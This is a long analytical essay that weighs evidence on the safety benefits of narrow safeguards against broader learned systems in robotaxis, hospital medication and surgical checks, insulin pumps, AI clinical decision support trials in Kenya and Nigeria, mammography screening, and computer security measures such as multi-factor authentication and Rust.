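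*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 24 crashes of driverless Tesla robotaxis in NHTSA's data through September. There were three a month from May to July, so Tesla's claim depended on what it considered notable. Another 19 crashes happened with monitors on board, and two of those caused injuries.

The newsletter's title claims more than these numbers support. Many of the crashes were trivial. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, mentions a collision with an SUV at 0.4 mph and a car that another driver hit in a parking lot. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes what NHTSA's data list as an injury crash, in which the car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a rider later reported seeking medical care.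 Minor contacts are also common in Waymo's reports, where 41% of collisions changed either vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. An earlier estimate in Grzelewski's article, that Tesla's robotaxis crashed nearly four times as often as human drivers, has the same weakness, because people rarely report minor contacts such as backing into a pole at 1 mph. However, those cars had monitors who may have prevented other crashes.

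Injury crashes are a fairer measure, but there are hardly any to compare. Over 2 million miles, there would be about 1.3 injury crashes at Waymo's rate and about 3.9 at the human rate in Phoenix, the lowest in Waymo's benchmark. Two would be unsurprising at either rate. The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* adds that Tesla often limits its service to outlying areas, which also makes the right human benchmark uncertain.

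In five of Tesla's crashes, a remote employee was driving the car. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. In four of the five, the employee took over after the car had stopped or could not continue. Handing control to a remote driver is a kind of fallback, but it is neither simple nor verified.

Even a much longer record would not settle the dispute over design. If Tesla's cars turned out to be more dangerous than Waymo's, the cause could be the missing lidar, the remote drivers, the lack of detailed maps or less experience, rather than the lack of a validation layer.

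### An experiment that would separate the parts

To measure what the layer contributes, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the sensors, roads and traffic the same. There are four combinations.

| | Without the validation layer | With the validation layer |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver | The human benchmark | Unknown |
| Learned driver | Unknown | Waymo's present record |

Pairing a human driver with the layer would show how much a very good safeguard can help an ordinary driver. This would require a car with Waymo's sensors in which the layer could overrule the human. Running the learned driver without the layer would show how much of the 82% comes from general learned competence. Nobody should do that on public roads, but Waymo could approximate that test by recording every path the layer rejects and simulating what would have happened if the car had followed it.

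A backstop that rarely acts could still be responsible for much of the benefit. Suppose the layer rejects one path every 10,000 miles, and 1% of the rejected paths would have led to an injury crash. Over 271.3 million miles, the layer would have prevented about 270 injury crashes. Without it, the learned driver would have had about 450 instead of 180, a 56% reduction relative to human drivers rather than 82%. If the layer rejected only one path per million miles, it would have prevented about three injury crashes, and nearly all of the reduction would come from the learned driver. These rates are invented, and Waymo's account of the layer doesn't include how often it intervenes.

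Nobody seems to have published a comparison of a commercial driverless car with and without its safety layer. The simulations of Perception Simplex and its successor made this comparison for a learned driver, but only for missed detections that the researchers staged.

Academic researchers could run the full comparison on open-source software, which they can take apart. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes suitable tests, built at the University of Michigan and run in simulation and on a track. In these tests, Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, showed 6 of 14 driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. A safety layer would have many mistakes to correct in such a system. Researchers might learn little about Waymo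 from the result, though, because a much better driver makes fewer mistakes, and those that remain may be the hardest to detect.

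## What have simple checks achieved in medicine?

Diabetes researchers have tested a narrow safeguard and a broader controller on the same insulin pump, the kind of experiment that is missing for driverless cars. Most checks in medicine are harder to judge because they work only if a busy nurse or doctor uses them. Hospital staff may skip barcode scans, rush surgical checklists and dismiss prescribing alerts.

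### Barcodes on drugs and wristbands

Before giving a drug, a nurse scans one barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the package. A computer compares both with the prescription and warns the nurse if the patient, drug, dose, route or time doesn't match. This comparison is about as easy to verify as a dose limit. In *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that staff in English hospitals make 37 million errors a year when giving drugs.

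*Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010) reports on 14,041 doses that observers watched nurses give at a US teaching hospital. Errors other than bad timing occurred in 11.5% of doses on units without barcodes and 6.8% on units with them, a reduction of 41%. Errors that two clinicians judged potentially harmful fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. Mistakes in copying out prescriptions fell from 6.1% to zero, probably because the hospital introduced electronic records along with the scanners, which removed the need for copying. The electronic records may therefore account for some of the other improvements too.

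Other estimates range from no effect to a 74% reduction. Raban, Gates and Westbrook (2021), in *Scanning medication administration systems*, reviewed 11 studies, eight of which had no comparison group. In one of the other three, errors other than bad timing fell by 54% on one ward but did not change significantly on a second. *Impact of interventions designed to reduce medication administration errors in hospitals* (2014) reports that errors fell by 29% when scanning was combined with electronic records. The 74% reduction was in an emergency department included in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* (Eze, Marufu and colleagues, 2025). Its error rate fell from 2.96% to 0.76%, but the counts were small, with 20 errors before and 5 after in about 670 doses each.

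Only one of the 11 studies, in a neonatal intensive care unit, measured harm to patients. Preventable harm from drugs fell from 0.86 to 0.43 cases per 1,000 doses, with no change at beds without the technology. Researchers usually count errors instead because harm is so rare. The observers at the teaching hospital watched 14,041 doses and saw 1,271 errors, not counting late and early doses. At 0.86 per 1,000, they would have expected to see about 12 cases of preventable harm, too few to measure a change reliably.

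Counting errors can mislead, though. In the neonatal unit, recorded errors rose because the new system was much better at detecting doses given at the wrong time, even though harm fell. Most errors also do little damage. Mahmoud and colleagues cite estimates that 7.5% of the 37 million are moderate or severe, and that all medication errors together contribute to 1,700 deaths a year in England. A 41% reduction in errors could therefore reduce serious harm by much more or much less than 41%, depending on which errors the scanner catches.

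### When nurses don't scan

Nearly 94% of US hospitals in a 2014 survey used barcodes, according to Raban and colleagues, but coverage in the accounting formula is the share of doses that nurses actually scan. Grailey, Hussain and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the facilitators and barriers to barcode medication administration by nursing staff* that nurses at a London hospital didn't scan 68.7% of the 164,810 doses they could have scanned over five weeks. If scanning prevents half of the errors in the doses it covers, it would prevent only about 16% of errors at that hospital.

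Scanning only the drug can reveal that it is the wrong drug, but not that the nurse is at the wrong bed. On the ward with the most scanning, of three that Grailey and colleagues studied closely, nurses scanned 39% of drugs but only 18% of wristbands.

All 27 nurses in the study thought scanning was good for safety, but awkward trolleys, broken equipment, short staffing and the time it took discouraged them. Packaging can also prevent scanning. Most drugs in US hospitals come in single-dose packs, while British nurses usually take doses from larger packs or from boxes that patients bring from home, and some of these have no usable barcode.

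*Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) reports that Dutch nurses departed from the scanning procedure in roughly two-thirds of 5,793 observed doses. Some didn't scan at all, and others scanned several drugs at once or ignored the alert. The odds of an error were about three times as high when nurses used a workaround. The workarounds may not have caused all of the extra errors, since a nurse in a hurry is more likely both to skip a scan and to make a mistake.

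### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the instruments. Each item is narrow, but together they cover many kinds of harm. The checklist relies entirely on the surgical team to stop and go through it.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals in cities from Toronto to Ifakara, Tanzania. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications from 11% to 7%. Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist quickly. In Ontario, a policy encouraged every hospital to use it. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared outcomes in the three months before and after each of 101 hospitals there introduced it.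 Each period included more than 100,000 operations. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%.

One explanation is that many Ontario surgical teams didn't use the list properly. Hospitals reported nearly perfect compliance, but Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health argued in an editorial that this was hard to believe (covered by The Hospitalist in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*). Suppose the checklist prevents 47% of deaths when a team uses it properly, as the 2009 figures imply. If Ontario teams did so in only one operation in five, deaths would fall by about 9%, which is close to what happened. Staff told to complete a form can tick every box after the operation, and the records will look the same as if the team had gone through the list.

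But the 2009 study probably overstated the benefit as well. It had no comparison hospitals, so the rising tide that Chen and colleagues describe could account for part of the result. It also recorded few deaths, about 56 among 3,733 patients before the checklist and roughly 30 among a similar number afterwards, so the true reduction in deaths could be from a little under 20% to about 65%. The Ontario data are compatible with a range from a 20% reduction to a slight increase. The two ranges only just overlap, at a reduction of a little under 20%.

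Even a 20% reduction in deaths would save about 140 lives every three months in Ontario, for very little money. Later reviews that pool many studies also report fewer deaths and complications, but *Safety of surgery*, an assessment of those reviews, rates confidence in their results as critically low. The checklist probably helps where teams take it seriously, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

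### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

A programme in Michigan enforced its checklist more strictly. Patients in intensive care often have a catheter in a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood through it. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, asked clinicians to follow five steps: wash their hands, use full sterile coverings, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible and remove catheters patients no longer needed. Except in an emergency, a colleague was supposed to stop the procedure if a doctor skipped a step while inserting a catheter. Across about 100 intensive care units, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months.

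English hospitals tried to repeat this. *'Matching Michigan'* (Bion, Richardson and colleagues, 2013) reports that the rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48. However, the decline didn't speed up after units received their training, and infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care fell at the same time. The researchers concluded that most of the improvement was probably part of a wider trend. English hospitals were already under pressure to reduce infections, so many units may have been doing much of what the programme required before they joined.

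A randomized trial better isolates the programme's own effect. Marsteller, Sexton and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 45 American intensive care units to start the programme immediately or later. The first group's rate fell to 1.33 infections per 1,000 catheter days, compared with 2.16 in the second, even though the first group had started with the higher rate. The programme therefore seems to work, but its effect is probably smaller than the original Michigan figures suggest.

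### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Prescribing software compares each new order with the patient's allergies, other drugs and usual dose range. If it finds a problem, it usually shows a warning that the doctor can dismiss. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings.

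Many of those overrides are correct, because dangerous prescriptions are rare and false alarms are common. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and the software flags 9 of them and about 500 (5%) of the safe ones. Only 9 of the 509 alerts are worth acting on, so a perfect doctor would override the other 98%. But real doctors stop reading alerts that are nearly always wrong, which is known as alert fatigue. If they dismiss 90% of alerts without looking, they will act on about one of the 9 that matter.

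A less sensitive check can prevent more harm if it raises fewer false alarms. If the software caught only 7 of the 10 dangerous prescriptions but raised 50 false alarms, doctors would see 57 alerts instead of 509. If this persuaded them to take half of the alerts seriously, they would prevent three or four dangerous prescriptions instead of one. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how adding warnings to a system can make it less safe.

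A hard stop is an alert that blocks a prescription. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial of an alert that made it very difficult to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can dangerously increase its effect. Clinicians gave up the order in 57% of cases, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. The rule covered only the drug combination, so it could not identify patients for whom the combination was worth the risk.

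Hard stops suit dose limits better, because some doses are wrong for almost every patient. Eze and colleagues describe a test in which 24 nurses used three kinds of infusion pump on a simulated ward. The smart pump had built-in dose limits, and the barcode pump also checked the patient's identity.

| Error the researchers set up | Ordinary pump | Smart pump | Smart pump with barcodes |
|---|---|---|---|
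| Dose above the hard limit | 38% corrected | 75% | 79% |
| Wrong patient | 46% | 58% | 88% |
| Wrong drug | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The dose limit roughly doubled the share of overdoses that nurses corrected, and the barcode raised the share of patient mix-ups they corrected by nearly as much. Neither check affected how often nurses corrected wrong-drug errors.

Few smart pump alerts in a Mexican intensive care unit caught significant errors. Staff programmed 124,229 infusions, and the pumps caught 36,942 settings outside the preset limits. Only 166 of these, about one in 220, were significant errors. Half of the 166 were overdoses in the highest risk category, and more than half of those overdoses involved insulin. Staff used the safety software for about 70% of infusions, so the limits did not protect the rest.

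### Two ways to run an insulin pump

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and many use a pump to deliver it. Too much insulin can make glucose fall so low that the person passes out, while too little leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over many years. Doctors generally want patients' glucose to stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

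A predictive low-glucose suspend feature deals only with low glucose and can't give extra insulin when glucose is high. A sensor under the skin tracks glucose, and the pump stops delivering insulin when the trend points to a low. If glucose is at 110 and falling by 2 a minute, it will reach 70 in 20 minutes, so the pump stops before then.

*Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Reduces Hypoglycemia in Adults, Adolescents, and Children* (Forlenza, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports the PROLOG trial of this feature. For three weeks, 103 people used a pump with the feature, and for another three weeks they used a pump and sensor without it. Average time below 70 mg/dL was 3.1% with the feature and 4.5% without it, a difference of about 20 minutes per day. Average glucose was 159 mg/dL in both periods, so pausing insulin did not raise it overall.

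Closed-loop control does more than the suspend feature, reducing insulin when glucose is heading down and increasing it when glucose is heading up. *Glycemic Outcomes of Use of CLC Versus PLGS in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Beck and Raghinaru, 2020) compared the two in 109 participants who had all just spent six months on closed-loop control. For 13 weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 54 to stay on it and 55 to switch to the suspend feature. Both groups had the same model of pump and sensor, so only the control software differed.

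| Average share of time | Closed-loop control | Suspend feature only |
|---|---|---|
| In range (70–180 mg/dL) | 67.6% | 60.4% |
| Above 180 | 31% | 38% |
| Below 70 | 1.75% | 1.84% |
| Below 54 | 0.29% | 0.31% |

The two were equally good at preventing low glucose. Median time below 70, which a few people with many lows can't distort, was also close, at 1.35% with closed-loop control and 1.48% with the suspend feature. Nobody in either group had a severe low. But after adjusting for differences between the groups, closed-loop control kept people in range for 5.9 percentage points more of the time, or about 85 minutes a day. Nearly all of that gain came from less time with high glucose.

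Before using closed-loop control, the people who switched had been in range 61.8% of the time and below 70 mg/dL 3.9% of the time. With the suspend feature, their time in range fell back to 60.4%, but their time below 70 mg/dL stayed at less than half its original level. The narrow safeguard thus prevented low glucose as well as the broader system did, but it did not reduce the high glucose that took up more than a third of the day.

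The closed-loop controller is broader than the suspend feature, but it is not a general learned system. Engineers designed its algorithm only to control glucose with one drug. The trial is therefore evidence about the value of covering more of a task, not about the value of learning the task from data. The trial measured glucose rather than the damage that high glucose eventually causes, and its participants were experienced users at university clinics, who might do better with either system than most patients would.

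A software problem forced the researchers to suspend closed-loop control for about four weeks, which affected 50 of the 54 people using it. The 67.6% time in range includes those weeks. Without them, it was 69.1%, and the adjusted gap grew to 7.5 points. The broader system therefore did better despite an outage that lasted almost a third of the trial. When available, it was active for a median of 88% of the time, and people in both groups used their sensors 97% of the time. Few hospital checks are used that consistently, and the likely reason is that the pump acts by itself, so no nurse or doctor has to remember it at each dose.

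## What has AI diagnostic skill achieved for patients?

A barcode scanner can catch a wrong drug, but it can't check the diagnosis. A language model can check a clinician's whole plan, and researchers have tested this in ordinary clinics. Because these systems only give advice, patients benefit only if the clinician acts on it.

The best evidence concerns AI Consult, a tool at Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Penda's patients usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda first tried a narrower tool, which used decision trees to remind staff of the guidelines for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that guideline adherence rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year, though other quality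 work at the time also helped. But the reminders didn't cover most of the conditions seen in the clinics, and clinical officers still made many mistakes in diagnosis and treatment.

AI Consult covers every visit. Each time the clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks optional advice. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge but can then ignore.

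### Fewer errors on paper

In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues then had 108 physicians rate the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without.

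Such high error rates suggest that the raters had demanding standards. They also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Agreement between two physicians rating the same visit was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters saw only the notes, which AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more fully, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff co-wrote it.

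Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, but only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain.

The tool had little effect until Penda pushed clinicians to use it. At first, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. After Penda appointed a champion at each clinic, coached individuals and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers, that share fell to 20%. Clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors than those colleagues in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% fewer afterwards.

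### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a later, larger trial at Penda's clinics that tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, missed diagnoses and death. Research staff phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each possible failure.

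Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, the trial didn't establish a benefit.

The two results probably point in opposite directions because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If AI cut failures by a fifth at each of two clinics, but one clinic had sicker patients and a larger share of the AI group, the AI group could still have a higher overall failure rate than the control group.

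| Treatment failures | Control group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic P | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic Z | 100 of 2,000 (5.0%) | 120 of 3,000 (4.0%) |
| Both clinics | 130 of 5,000 (2.6%) | 136 of 5,000 (2.7%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic and worse overall. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this distortion, so the adjusted figure is a better estimate of AI Consult's effect. Agweyu and colleagues also found estimates favouring AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than if each clinic had been estimated separately, because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average across clinics.

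The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. On similar assumptions, a trial would need roughly 35,000 patients to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. Hospital admissions and deaths were rarer, affecting 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* estimates that detecting modest effects on such outcomes would require more than 100,000 patients.

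As in the earlier study, the notes improved. The family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. But the trial found no clear change in several things clinicians did, such as prescribing antibiotics to feverish patients, which happened for 76% of them with AI Consult and 79% without it.

### The model, the workflow or the patients?

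The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in about 92% of cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified only 28% of the time.

Few of these alerts seem to have been false alarms, unlike most hospital drug alerts. Alert fatigue may still have played a part, since 45% of AI-group visits at the start of the 2025 study began with a red alert. But from the figures, the workflow appears to have been a bigger problem than the model. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, and the 2025 study had shown that incentives could matter a lot.

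Even so, following every alert might not have helped patients much. For example, Penda set the tool to give a red alert when vital signs such as temperature were not recorded. Recording them is good practice, but most patients would recover without it. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, told the University of Birmingham that many conditions in primary care resolve by themselves, so better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly.

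The low rate of treatment failure limits how many failures any tool can prevent here, and the workflow determines how many of those it does prevent. As a made-up example, suppose that treatment fails for about 20 of every 1,000 patients, that half of those failures would happen even with perfect care, and that the AI gives good advice on all of the other 10. If clinicians act on a fifth of that advice, it prevents two failures per 1,000 patients. If they always act on it, it prevents 10, which is about the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect.

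A newer model might also detect problems that GPT-4o missed. A review of red alerts can't show how many problems GPT-4o missed, because it leaves out visits where the software should have raised an alert and didn't. Korom and colleagues describe three patients for whom AI Consult failed to suggest a safer course, including one who received an unsuitable drug in early pregnancy.

Rare successes are also hard to see in average results. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy in Nairobi who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. Njeri said she would otherwise have missed it. Even if she had, the defect might not have caused a treatment failure within 14 days, so the trial's results may not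 reflect the benefit of finding it.

### Physicians who had seen the patient

Whether the model's advice was good depends on who judges it. The Kenyan reviewers worked from notes, which may leave out what the clinician missed. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) relied on the judgment of physicians who had examined the same patients.

At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients. They wrote a care plan for each patient, got feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician at the clinic then independently saw and treated the patient, and later rated the health worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which. Because of an early software error, the ratings are usable only for the last 491 patients. Nobody treated a patient on the basis of the AI's advice, so the study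 measured the quality of the plans, not patient outcomes.

The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, but the physicians saw little or no improvement. They found at least one error in about 64% of the original plans, and the revised plans showed no statistically significant improvement. The share with a missing medication fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, but the number of useless tests rose.

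Laboratory results were no more encouraging. The AI improved malaria testing by leading health workers to order fewer tests that came back negative. But it also led them to add 27 anaemia tests, of which only one (about 4%) was positive. Broad testing of patients with symptoms found anaemia in about 11%, so the AI was not identifying the patients most likely to have it.

Abaluck and colleagues then asked academic doctors to review the notes of 59 patients, chosen mostly because the physician had rated the original plan as harmful or had seen a big change. From the notes, they judged that the AI had reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had met the same patients saw a reduction of about 4 points, which could have been chance. The academic doctors may have been right, since much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure, where they gave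 more credit for treating a long-term risk. But the gap is a reason to be cautious about the error reductions in Kenya, which also came from reading notes.

The same caution applies to the 92% of red alerts that seemed appropriate. In Nigeria, 53% of the AI's suggestions would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Health workers followed 37% of the helpful suggestions and 34% of the unhelpful ones, so they barely filtered the advice. More coaching could have made them follow bad suggestions as well as good ones. These figures are based on the assumption that the physician's plan was correct, which won't always have been true, and another language model sorted the suggestions. Still, the figures make it harder to blame the workflow alone.

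Poor notes explain part of the problem. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about laboratory tests improved, but its suggestions about drugs changed little.

### Very high scores on simulated cases

Stronger systems diagnose much better than generalist doctors in simulations. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of one such system, MAI-DxO. It simulates a panel of clinical experts and works towards a diagnosis step by step (Revell, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, 2026). In the study, both the system and generalist physicians could ask questions and order tests before deciding.

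| Correct diagnoses | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) criticized an earlier version of the test, in which physicians could not use textbooks or consult colleagues and got only 20% right. The physicians who scored 36% had reference materials, which answers part of that criticism, but they were still generalists working on cases that a hospital would normally send to specialists.

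Begeek's *DxO : l’IA de Microsoft affiche des résultats prometteurs pour le diagnostic médical* (2026) adds that the results depend heavily on the underlying AI model and that the panel design brings only limited gains in emergency cases. Much of the skill therefore seems to come from the general model.

The simulation makes the task easier in ways that matter for patients. Someone has already examined the patient, written down the findings and established the diagnosis, whereas health workers in Kano often failed to record what the physician noticed. Every case in the journal also ends in a diagnosis, usually an interesting one, so the cases can't show how often the system would order needless tests for people who would soon recover on their own. The simulation also doesn't require a clinician to accept the diagnosis or a treatment to work. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores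 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish what would happen to patients.

### A narrow system that learned its job

AI has a far smaller task in breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to screening in which AI scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

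This system is as narrow as a safeguard, but it learned to recognize cancer from data, so the evidence that it is safe has to come from large trials like this one.

The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. Some are tumours that the radiologists missed, and others have grown since. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Chance could explain the difference, though AusDoc's headline presents it as a 12% cut. The trial was designed to show that using AI would not raise interval cancers by more than 20% compared with two radiologists, and it did.

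Screening with AI also had higher sensitivity, finding 80.5% of all known cancers compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

These rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, or 76 more. But there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, 82 instead of 93. Some of the other 65 or so extra cancers would presumably have turned up at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Finding a cancer early can save a life, and Nordic Life Science's *AI* reports that the extra cancers were mainly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. It will take much longer to learn how many deaths this prevents.

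The clearest gain was a lighter workload for radiologists. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in their screen reading. This was possible because the AI's score directly determined how many radiologists read each image, so nobody had to notice an alert and decide whether to believe it.

### How many errors make one harm?

The Kenyan studies allow a rough estimate of how often averting a treatment error prevents a treatment failure. Korom and colleagues calculated that AI Consult would avert treatment errors in about 29,000 of Penda's 400,000 visits a year. The trial's central estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, or about 2,000 a year across the same number of visits. That is about 14 averted errors for every prevented failure. The trial's range runs from 5,200 fewer failures a year to 400 more, so the true effect could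 be zero. The comparison is loose, partly because the trial did not include the coaching, but counting each averted error as a prevented harm would probably overstate the benefit several times over.

These studies show that AI has diagnostic skill, but none has yet shown that this skill prevents harm to patients. In driving, by contrast, the number of crashes directly reflects a driverless car's skill. The lack of proof doesn't mean the potential benefit is small. Serious harm is more common in a hospital than in a Nairobi clinic, and a wrong hospital diagnosis can matter within hours, so each averted error might prevent more harm. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but Begeek reports that the aim is to compare its recommendations with those of doctors, which would again measure decisions rather than harm to patients.

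## What has prevented computer intrusions, and what has AI added?

Most intruders get into a computer by logging in as somebody else or by exploiting a vulnerability, a mistake in software that lets them do something its makers didn't intend. Simple defences exist against both. So far, AI has mostly helped by finding vulnerabilities, which prevents intrusions only if somebody fixes them.

### Login codes and hardware keys

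Multi-factor authentication requires something besides a password, such as a code from a text message, a tap in a phone app or a hardware key that plugs into the computer. Someone who has stolen only the password can't log in.

Meyer and Burt (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied Microsoft business accounts that had shown suspicious activity. They estimated that multi-factor authentication cut the risk of compromise by 99.2% for all accounts and by 98.6% for accounts whose passwords had leaked. More than 99.99% of the accounts with it stayed secure, but that figure overstates its effect because most accounts without it stay secure too. Organisations that turn it on may be more careful in other ways, but that could hardly explain a roughly hundredfold difference in risk.

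Dedicated apps did better than text messages. A convincing fake login page can collect a code as easily as a password. But a hardware key's reply is valid only for the web address where the user registered the key, so a fake page can't use it even if the user is fooled.

In 2019 Google and researchers at two American universities published the share of attacks that each kind of second step blocked.

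| Second step | Automated attacks | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Hardware key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

How well the text message works depends on how hard the attacker tries. Google has used hardware keys for its own staff, more than 85,000 people, since early 2017. In 2018 it told the security journalist Brian Krebs that it had confirmed no takeovers of staff accounts since introducing the keys. Google didn't say how many takeovers it had before, so nobody can calculate the percentage reduction, but the record is impressive because its staff are an obvious target.

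### Languages that rule out a kind of mistake

Programs written in C and C++ can mistakenly read or write outside the memory they are supposed to use, and attackers can sometimes use such a mistake to take control of the whole machine. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, checks each program before it runs and rejects any that might break Rust's memory rules. This safeguard is narrow and largely verifiable. The exception is code that programmers mark as "unsafe", where they must do some of the checks themselves.

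Google started writing new Android code in Rust and left most of the old code alone. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so their share shrank not only because other kinds of flaw became more common.

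Google (2025) reports that its Rust code has about a thousandth as many of these flaws per line as its C and C++ code. It had found one in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. One flaw is too few for a precise rate, but even five would mean a thousandth of the density. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since Android may use Rust for different jobs than C and C++, but it is hard to think of a difference in jobs that would explain so large a gap.

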